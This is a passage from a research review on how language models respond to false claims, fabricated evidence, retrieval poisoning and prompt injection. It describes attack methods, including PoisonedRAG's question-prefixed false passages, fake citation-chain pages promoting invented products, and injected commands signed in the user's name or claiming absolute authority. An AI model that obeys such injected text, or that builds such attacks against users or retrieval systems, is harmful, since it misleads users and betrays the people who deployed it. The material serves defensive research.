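| Qwen, reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

Under Bayes' rule, the prior and the evidence add up in log-odds, so the shift in log-odds measures the effect of an endorsement separately from how likely the answer seemed before. In the original models, a reliable source moved the log-odds as far towards a false answer as towards a true one. The wrong options were random, so this result doesn't depend on picking especially plausible ones. For claims by the user, the true answer had a small advantage in Llama and a larger one in Qwen.

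This is some of the best evidence that support works equally well for true and false claims, but the two sets of claims were not perfectly matched. The true claims concerned questions the model had got wrong, and the false claims concerned questions it had got right. The model probably also gave the claimed answers different starting probabilities. A right answer that it had narrowly missed would have started with a higher probability than a random wrong option, so an equal shift would more often be enough to make the model switch to the right answer.

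Removing the weights reduced both kinds of shift. With a reliable source, Llama's response to true claims fell by 53 percent and its response to false ones by 40 percent. In Qwen, the reductions were 25 and 36 percent. Both models became less sycophantic, but Llama's response to corrections weakened more than its response to errors.

The team then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. In Llama, 38.8 percent of the weights it found also appeared in the first search, and in Qwen 30.2 percent did. Two searches for sycophancy with different examples shared 84.7 and 69.9 percent. A search based on recalling facts shared only about 1 percent with the sycophancy search, so answering factual questions doesn't alone explain the overlap.

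In Llama, the weights shared by the two behaviours may partly produce a tendency to pick whichever option the prompt recommends, which is simpler than weighing evidence. Removing these weights reduced the effect of claims that named an answer by 35 to 53 percent, but reduced the effect of doubts that named no alternative by only 11 to 17 percent. In Qwen, removing the shared weights reduced both effects by similar amounts.

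Training can separate useful and harmful persuasion better than these methods did. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated dialogues in which one model tried to change another's answer, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Models trained only to resist errors or only to accept corrections became poor at the other task, and training on both gave the best overall results. The training data used the correct answers to distinguish good changes from bad ones, but a model doesn't have those answers when it reads a stranger's page. It can learn to use clues that tend to go with correctness, such as its own confidence, but those clues won't help when the false claim has them too.

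### Fabricated evidence

An endorsement alone gives a claim little support. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone also fabricates evidence. For their benchmark, MISBELIEF, they had GPT-4.1 write three false claims about each of 1,600 news articles, for a total of 4,800. The easy claims are obvious falsehoods, the medium ones mix accurate and invented details, and the hard ones subtly distort the article. GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim, then criticised their authenticity and revised them over several rounds.

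One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America for hours. The first evidence for it was a comment from someone surprised to learn that eclipses could do this. After three rounds of revision, the evidence had become a report that Televisión Nacional de Chile had interviewed local astronomers about the danger to satellite communications.

The models under test rated each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The scores below are for GPT-5, and the last column shows how many claims it rated above 3 after the third revision.

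| Claims | No evidence | First draft | One revision | Three revisions | Rated above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 2.86 | 37% |
| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 64% |
| Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 74% |

The first drafts had little effect on belief, and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical of the medium and hard claims. A single revision produced most of the increase in belief. Revision roughly doubled the length of the evidence, raised the share of pieces that contained a date or time from 4 to 44 percent, and raised the share that named one of five major news organisations from under 1 percent to about 27 percent. These features changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. But an early comment like the one about the eclipse gives no reason to believe the claim, whereas the later report describes people who would know whether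 it was true. This may explain why revision had a large effect here, while rhetorical style had little effect in the tests by Becker and colleagues, where even the plain version stated a relevant false fact.

A claim's own plausibility still mattered when the evidence was good. Even after three revisions, GPT-5 rated only half as many easy claims above 3 as hard ones. Obvious falsehoods started with lower scores and gained slightly less from the evidence, as one would expect if fit with prior knowledge and apparent support both contribute to the score.

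Wan and colleagues report that belief scores rose by 93.0 percent on average. This figure averages the relative increases across three levels of difficulty and seven sets of results, two of which come from the same model. A score that goes from 1.5 to 3 has risen by 100 percent, although 3 is only the middle of the scale. The average absolute increase was about 1.6 points. The models are at least a year old, and Shapira and colleagues tested none of them in their main experiment.

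The prompt probably widened the gap by asking for a rating "based on the provided evidence" even when there was none. A model could give a claim a low score because nothing supported it, without recognising that it was false. True claims would have helped to show whether this happened, but MISBELIEF has none. A true but surprising claim from the same articles might also have scored low without evidence and high with it. The benchmark therefore shows that fabricated evidence can be very effective, but not whether genuine evidence for a true claim would be more effective.

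Qwen-turbo, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, was more credulous when it reasoned. With three rounds of revised evidence, its average score on hard claims was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. With no evidence, the scores were nearly the same, at 2.03 and 2.09. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to build on the premises it is given and look for coherence among them instead of checking them against what it knows. That is plausible, but a comparison within one model can't establish it for reasoning models in general.

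In 800 everyday questions related to the claims, the false evidence also changed 29 percent of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. The team picked these questions from cases in which the evidence had already misled GPT-5, so the rate across all claims would probably be lower.

### Warning a model about the evidence

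As a defence, Wan and colleagues had a model read the evidence first and attach a note about the intent behind it. GPT-5's average score on the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made it better at describing the tricks involved.

The instructions require a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, whether or not the evidence is deceptive, so genuine evidence for a true claim would also trigger one. A defence that lowered belief in every supported claim would have performed just as well on MISBELIEF. The warnings also assessed the facts as well as the intent. In one example, about a portrait that supposedly showed Bonnie Prince Charlie as a woman, the warning said that no credible scholarship supported the claim. Some of the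 benefit may have come from these factual assessments.

Becker and colleagues tested a warning on both true and false passages by adding one sentence to the prompt saying that the context might be unreliable. In groups of three models that voted on an answer, the warning recovered up to 18 points of the accuracy lost to false passages and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passages were true. This is more encouraging than the result from Shapira and colleagues, whose prompts reduced the uptake of good and bad claims together. Differences between the two tests could explain this. A group's vote can hide one model's loss of trust in a true passage, and accuracy may not fall when a model ignores a true passage, because it often knows the answer anyway. Distrust lowers accuracy mainly on questions that the model would get wrong without help.

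### Advice with a stated accuracy

Bayes' rule gives an exact standard when there are only two possible answers and the adviser's accuracy is known. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $q$ the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

$$\frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}.$$

This is above one half only when $c$ is greater than $q$, so the model should change its answer when the adviser's reliability is higher than the model's confidence. Advice that is right 50 percent of the time is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect.

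*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models depart from this standard. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. When Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, it changed its answer more often than not unless its confidence exceeded a certain level.

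| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma sometimes changed its answer even with no advice, so not all of the gap in the first row is due to the adviser. But across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it almost exactly as far as the rule would. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39.2 percent of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85.0 percent when that answer was hidden.

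Kumaran and colleagues made up the adviser, set its answer to agree or disagree with Gemma's, and assigned it whatever accuracy the experiment called for. They had also adjusted the difficulty so that Gemma would be right about three quarters of the time. Each question had two options, so opposing advice was right only when Gemma's first answer was wrong. That happened in roughly a quarter of cases, even when the prompt described the adviser as 90 percent accurate. Gemma still changed its mind more often because of a higher stated accuracy. Anyone who inserts a false answer can also insert a false record for its source. Models can also form views during training about which sources are reliable, which a later section covers.

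Truth made a large difference when the model could work out the answer. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8 percent of the time. So the model checked the given answer against the question, though it kept an obvious error about a quarter of the time.

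### Whether truth helps in a debate

An opponent may be able to expose a false argument even when a reader can't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent when they answered without the story or a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which suggests skill at arguing helped the truthful side more.

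The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so the truthful debater had a kind of evidence that its opponent couldn't forge. A model reading a stranger's web page has no guarantee that the evidence there is genuine.

Later work found a smaller and less general benefit from debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a single adviser arguing for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges did better with debate on every type of task. They also did better with debate than judges who answered alone when they lacked a text that the debaters had read, but results on other tasks were mixed. Inserted content usually resembles the single adviser's argument, because the model's input contains no opposing argument.

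Becker and colleagues had groups of three models discuss a question without a separate judge, and gave one of the three a true or a false passage. On commonsense questions, one correctly informed model gave the group 48 to 81 percent of the improvement that came from informing all three, while one misinformed model caused only 25 to 28 percent of the damage that came from misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions that needed several steps, and there was no gap for GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the three models tested.

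This is a practical advantage for truth, but it may owe little to the quality of true arguments. The other two models had read no passage and often knew the right answer already, so a correctly informed model was more likely to be in a group that agreed with it, while a misinformed one had to persuade the others. When most of the group had read the false passage, discussion recovered some of the lost accuracy on every task for two of the models tested. Their accuracy was up to 24 points higher than in a vote among three models that had read the same passages but hadn't talked. Llama-3.3-70B benefited less consistently, and on the commonsense questions it did worse after discussion than in a vote.

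## Retrieved pages on subjects the model knows little about

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the false text into the model's input themselves. A false web page reaches the model only if a search retrieves it, and the page competes with everything else published on the subject. If the subject is obscure or invented, there may be no other pages, and the model may not have learned an answer that conflicts with the false one.

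### From a query to an answer

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation works in two steps, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out formally. A program called a retriever first turns the question $Q$ and every text $T_i$ in a collection into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. It then gives each text a score for how similar its embedding is to that of the question:

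$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)\big).$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ produce the embeddings, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a standard similarity measure such as the dot product. In the second step, the $k$ highest-scoring texts go into the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

This score does not depend on whether a text is true. If the question is who runs OpenAI, a passage that names Tim Cook should score about as well as one that names Sam Altman, because both are about who runs OpenAI. The false passage will probably score higher if its author has copied the wording of the question.

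A search agent, which is a model that runs its own web searches, turns the user's request into a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results. Each result has an address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and often the text of the page. The agent then searches again or writes its answer. Commercial search engines consider more than a page's similarity to the query, and a site's reputation may be some guide to its accuracy. But that helps only if a reputable site has covered the subject.

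A model could reject a false page that contradicts what it learned in training, but it has no such knowledge of a new or invented subject. To reject a false page on one of these subjects, it would have to treat the lack of other information as a reason for doubt. Lai and Huang's results on recent news suggest that models often don't, since true passages had no visible advantage over false ones.

### PoisonedRAG

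Zou and colleagues made RAG systems give false answers that the team had chosen in advance. The attack works only if the retriever selects the planted text and the model gives the chosen answer after reading it, so the team built each text from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and tried again if a model that read the passage gave a different answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. To get the passage retrieved, the team put the question in front of it, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself.

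For each of 100 questions, researchers planted five texts supporting a false answer in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the false answer to 97 percent of the questions. Across the eight models tested, all now several generations old, the figure ranged from 88 to 97 percent.

Comparisons with other planted texts show that both conditions matter. The figures below are for PaLM 2.

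| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved texts | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters chosen to match many questions | 99% | 1% |
| Characters chosen to make the model give the answer | 0% | 2% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The system retrieved five texts and the team had planted five, so the model usually read only planted texts. The true passages were still in the collection but had dropped out of the top five. The 97 percent figure therefore measures what happens when every document in the input supports the same falsehood, which is less dramatic than the size of the collection suggests. It is close to the 96 percent that Xie and colleagues found for a single fluent passage.

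*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises the attack, arguing that it works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Used on their own, the false passages made up less than half of the retrieved texts and still succeeded 69 percent of the time. This is consistent with the criticism, because many of the other retrieved texts may not have contained the correct answer.

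Every answer that Zou and colleagues chose was false, so their experiment shows that a planted text can work without being true, but not whether a true one would work better.

### Invented products in search results

Newer models differ much more from one another. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request they chose a product or service to promote, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote web pages that recommended it. The pages contained 528 fabricated sources. A search returned up to ten results, and the fakes replaced the first result or the first three, so the agents usually saw several genuine pages as well. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the product or service.

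The team tried six ways of presenting the recommendation. Two hid text in the page's code, where a human visitor wouldn't see it. One of these texts was an order to recommend the product, and the other was supposed evidence for it. A third put the claim in the snippet but not on the page. A fourth used one page that seemed to come from an institution or an expert. The last two used three pages each. In the false consensus, a review, a forum thread and a news article agreed without mentioning one another. In the citation chain, a review cited an authoritative-looking page, and a forum post cited both.

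Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 attacks. The table gives the success rates against the other 12 models.

| Model | Hidden command | Hidden claim | Snippet | False authority | False consensus | Citation chain | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
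| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
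| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |

Each model faced each kind of attack 44 times, so a single case is 2.3 percent. The attacks that worked most often made a claim look well supported. The citation chain worked 37.2 percent of the time on average and the false consensus 24.8 percent, while hidden text and misleading snippets rarely worked. The hidden command and the hidden claim appeared in the same places on the same pages, but the command succeeded in 2 of 572 cases and the claim in 14, 8 of them with Gemini 3 Flash.

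Adding more fake pages also made the attack more successful, as long as the pages looked different. As the false consensus grew from one page to two to three, its success rate with Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39 to 55 to 77 percent. Extra copies of one authoritative page had little effect, and the rank of the fakes in the list made no significant difference. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, if one page multiplies the odds of a claim by $r$, then $n$ independent pages multiply them by $r^n$, while a copy adds nothing. But the same people had planted all three pages to promote the same product, so the pages weren't independent and together deserved no more weight than one.

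Success also varied by subject. Across all the models, the citation chain worked in 65.7 percent of cases on consumer technology, 42.0 percent on law, 23.1 percent on health, and 18.2 percent on finance. Perhaps models have firmer prior answers about medicine and investment than about brands of software, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure those answers, and the requests differed in other ways too.

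Some attacks shifted an answer without producing a recommendation. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it leaned towards the attacker's goal. In 15.0 percent of the failed citation chains, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in a search with no fake pages. The same was true of 2.5 percent of the failed hidden commands, though some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between runs.

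Chen and colleagues' instructions also required the pages' background facts, such as regulations and basic statistics, to be verifiable. Only the central claim about the product was false, so someone who checked a page sentence by sentence would find most of it correct. The false claim was the hardest part to check, because the team invented the brands and replaced any name that turned out to belong to a real product. Genuine pages were therefore unlikely to contradict it.

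The experiment didn't test whether the true background made the false claim more convincing, because all the pages had a true background. To test this, researchers would need to put the same claim among false background facts and compare the results.

The team also had no true pages for comparison. Their control was a search without any fakes, and in 572 such runs no model recommended the chosen product, which confirms that the fake pages caused the recommendations. To measure the effect of truth, the team would have needed honest pages about real products that were just as obscure. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect record is hard to interpret. It often flagged the fakes as possibly coordinated, which suggests that it detected them, but it might also have rejected honest pages about an unfamiliar brand.

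The same problem affects the team's defence, a system prompt that told agents to compare sources and treat web pages as potentially hostile. It reduced the success rate for all three models tested, for example from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7. The prompt may have improved the models' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgements on a sample. The team also had Opus rewrite some of the pages, and at most one outcome in 308 changed. But they ran that check on GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected nearly every attack, so the result is weak evidence about models that are easier to fool.

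A smaller experiment comes closer to comparing real and invented things. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini about skills, which are add-ons that let an AI agent do new tasks, for OpenClaw, a real assistant program. With genuine search results, Claude denied that OpenClaw or its skills were a legitimate option in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three fake pages promoted an invented skill, Claude refused all ten requests, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill every time and supplied the command to install it.

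Claude made no such denials in 11 tests with genuine results about another agent program and ordinary developer tools. When the team repeated the attack on OpenClaw and two other agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, although it had resisted 262 of the 264 attacks in the main experiment. It ran few searches in that experiment, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relies on its existing knowledge. That would protect it on questions about password managers, if it has information about several real ones, but not on questions about unfamiliar add-ons. The team didn't vary familiarity separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

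### A made-up disease and a made-up contest

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, by April Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was explaining its cause, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might match.

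The preprints' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that all of it was made up. The chatbots may have overlooked these passages, or they may never have received them, since a search sometimes returns only a snippet.

It is also unclear how information about the disease reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data works, but she acknowledges that chatbots also take in live information from the internet. The first answers appeared only a few months after publication, so search is the more likely route for at least some of them.

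The chatbots' answers depended on how the question was worded. The word "bixonimania" was new, so a search for it would have found little except the planted pages. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that she also tried describing only the symptoms. The chatbots then suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, and came to bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned screens. This fits the idea that a false claim is most likely to be repeated when no other information competes with it, though her account is anecdotal. Later, a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited the invented disease as an emerging condition, which made it appear better supported than the planted pages had.

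In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Training could not have picked up the page that quickly, so the systems must have found it by searching. Almost nobody had been searching for the subject, which made it easy for one page to dominate, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim, either because it was more discerning or because it was slower to pick up the page.

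Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page of her own about a later contest, but a chatbot went on naming Germain. Both pages were false, so truth can't explain why only his worked. Germain thinks his worked because the claim appeared on more pages, including some blog posts and his own BBC article, which explained that it was untrue. If he is right, publishing a correction can make chatbots more likely to repeat the false claim.

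When Gizmodo later tried the question, Google answered that it knew of no prominent technology journalists who were competitive hot dog eaters. ChatGPT, after some prompting, attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo suspected that the companies had updated their systems. The models may also have retrieved the new articles about the hoax, in which case true pages overcame the false one once they were published.

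Neither Osmanovic Thunström nor Germain published a true page for comparison. Their tests show that chatbots can repeat a false page, but not whether a true page would have had an advantage. Germain could easily have tested this by publishing an equally obscure fact about himself at the same time. If the chatbots had repeated both the fact and the false claim within a day, that would have been some evidence that truth gave no advantage on such subjects.

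### Planted in bulk, or nothing else to find

State propaganda is the subject of a similar dispute. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it is really aimed at language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

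Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed with this explanation later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They attributed this mainly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. Their figures aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's because the questions differed. Some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it.

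The two explanations overlap, since publishing in bulk is one way to fill a void, but they lead to different predictions. If volume causes the repetition, more propaganda should lead to more repetition even on subjects that reliable outlets have covered well. Repetition caused by voids should instead fall once a few good articles appear, even if the propaganda stays online.

The experiments with planted pages partly support both sides. Zou and colleagues succeeded by filling all five places in the model's input, and someone who publishes enough pages could do the same on a well-covered subject. Germain needed only one page because no one else had written about his subject. Chen and colleagues found that copies of a page added little but different sources added a lot. A network that republishes one article on 150 sites falls between these cases, because the text is the same but the sources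 look different.

A model that knows little about a subject should accept a true page about it as readily as a false one. But false claims may be more likely to concern subjects that few other pages cover. Reporters cover important events that happen and have little reason to write about ones that don't, so the first page about an invented event will often be the only one until somebody debunks it.

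## Prompt injection: commands, and the claims around them

In Chen and colleagues' tests of search agents, a hidden command to recommend a product worked in only 2 of 572 cases, while sets of pages making false claims often worked. Security researchers have nevertheless studied injected commands far more than false claims. Although a command can't be true or false, it usually comes with claims that can be.

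Suppose a member of a gardening club asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of the last meeting, which are in a file that any member can edit. Someone has added a note at the end asking the assistant to write a limerick about tomatoes. According to the note, the user wrote it, the club secretary has approved it, and the summary is already finished. Each of these claims about who is speaking, what someone has authorised and whether the task is done could be true or false. If they were all true, the assistant would have good reason to write the limerick.

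As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, a model receives the user's instructions and the text of emails and web pages as a single sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between them. Ignoring every instruction in a document would prevent an agent from doing legitimate tasks, such as following an installation guide when the user asks it to. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that the same instruction may be trustworthy in a site's official interface and malicious in a user review, and that researchers have hardly tested whether agents can tell the difference.

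In one respect, the claims around a command are easier to check than a claim about a drug dose. The system has a record of the user's request and often has the user's name, so it can sometimes detect a false claim without searching for outside evidence.

### Right and wrong names in AgentDojo

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether accurate details make an injected command more likely to succeed. They built simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat systems, in which an agent carries out tasks such as paying a bill. Each of the 629 test cases pairs a user's task with one an attacker wants done. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could realistically put it, such as an email or a web page. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending money.

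The team's most effective single message was signed as if by the user and asked the model to do the attacker's task before the user's. They tried it on GPT-4o with different names for the user and the model.

| Names in the message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

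Getting both names right produced 12 more successes in 629 cases than saying nothing specific, a gain within the margin of error. Getting either name wrong, a detectable error, cut the success rate by about half.

GPT-4o could detect the errors because its instructions included the user's name, and it had presumably learned its own name in training. A wrong name therefore didn't match the one the model would have given without the message. The model may have treated the mismatch as a sign of fraud, or as a sign that the message was meant for someone else. In either case, a wrong name that the model couldn't check might not have weakened the attack.

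The message's main claim, that the user wrote it, was false in all six versions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of accurate details around a false claim, which the correct names made more plausible. To test the main claim, researchers would need cases in which the user really had left the note. AgentDojo has only a distant equivalent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it can also run the attacker's task as a genuine user request, to check whether the agent is able to do it. But that request arrives in the user's own message, so the comparison changes where the request appears as well as whether it really comes from the user.

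The claims around the command seem to have mattered a lot. When the injected text was only a to-do item or an order to ignore earlier instructions, with no claim about who was speaking, it succeeded in about 4 to 6 percent of cases. The paper's comparison of wordings gives 57.7 percent for the message in the user's name. That is probably a misprint for 47.7, since an attack that used the best wording for each task scored slightly below the printed figure. The message in the user's name was also longer and more polite, and it told the model that it could do the user's task afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the claim about the speaker.

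Debenedetti and colleagues also found that attacks rarely succeeded when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. A command can't be true, but it can be more or less plausible as a request from the user.

### Hidden text in graded papers

Current models resist simple commands better than GPT-4o did, at least when they grade papers. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School report, describes about 40,000 gradings of 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. Models scored each paper out of 10, with or without injected text demanding full marks. The injected text was either a sentence telling the grader to disregard its instructions or a paragraph asserting absolute authority over all earlier instructions, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

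The injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude's scores hardly changed, but Gemini's rose by more than 10 points when the long text was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. The scores of GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 points on average.

The long version had more than twice the effect of the short one on the newer models and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The claim to authority may have helped, but the long text also gave more detailed instructions and took up more of the input. A long version without the claim would have shown how much the claim added. The claim was false every time, so the experiment can't show whether a genuine instruction from a teacher would have had more effect than a forged one.

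Models rarely mentioned the injections, even when they resisted them. The newer models mentioned them in 1.4 percent of gradings, and Claude, which resisted best, in 0.1 percent. Models commented on the long version in 0.6 percent of gradings and on the short one in 2.3 percent. A teacher who relied on the model to report tampering would therefore miss almost all of it.

### Commands on the live web

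Laboratory attacks may differ from the text that people put on web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands, and added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

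Most of these injections were blunt and repetitive. Only 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them, and 99 percent contained a direct command to the model to abandon its task. Appeals to authority were less common and usually only reinforced the command. The paper reports these appeals separately for each purpose, and one injection can have several purposes, so the counts imply a range for their overall share, from about 11 to 23 percent. One template, found on 540 pages of a single site, combined a command with a claim about evidence. It described the page as the authoritative source on its subject and instructed models to trust no other source.

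Not everyone who planted these commands was an attacker in the usual sense. Site operators themselves planted about 78 percent of the injections. More than 4,000 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from automated copying, about 3,000 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Many of the operators could truthfully say that they owned the site and didn't want anyone to copy it, but the truth of that claim doesn't settle whether a visitor's assistant should obey the command.

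The team tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. When the models received only a page's plain text, they followed the command in 3.9 percent of runs overall and 8.0 percent of runs with the small models. When they received the page's code, which can reveal that text is hidden from human readers, the overall rate fell to 1.1 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent when they received the full server response, but about a quarter of those runs failed with errors, mostly because the input was too long.

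The survey doesn't show that people who plant text prefer commands to false claims, because a page with a false statement and no command would contain none of the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues searched for. They describe their count as a lower bound that may miss implicit or disguised injections. A similar Google study, published in April 2026, examined how far malicious actors were already using such attacks. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched Common Crawl for known injection patterns and found pranks, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. That search would also have missed pages that only made false claims.

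### False claims with no command

A direct comparison suggests that false claims deserve more attention. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), researchers attacked language-model agents that trade on financial markets. False information was 4.5 times as effective as injected commands, and it worked on models from several companies. A trading agent is supposed to respond to news, so it can act on a false report without departing from its task.

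False claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which eight models reviewed code with planted comments saying it had already passed an audit. The comments made no significant difference to the models' verdicts. The models could inspect the code themselves, so they may have had less reason to rely on the comments.

Schlichtkrull tested models on false and misleading material that they had no such direct way to check. Claude Opus 4 wrote 60 fictional scenarios, ten each on finance, healthcare, law, politics, charity and useless products, and Schlichtkrull edited them to make them more plausible. In each scenario, an assistant doing research for a user had found a document, such as one describing an investment scheme that supposedly returned 8 to 12 percent a month. The model had to say yes or no to passing the information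 on to the user.

Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both. The table gives the percentage of documents that the 19 models passed on.

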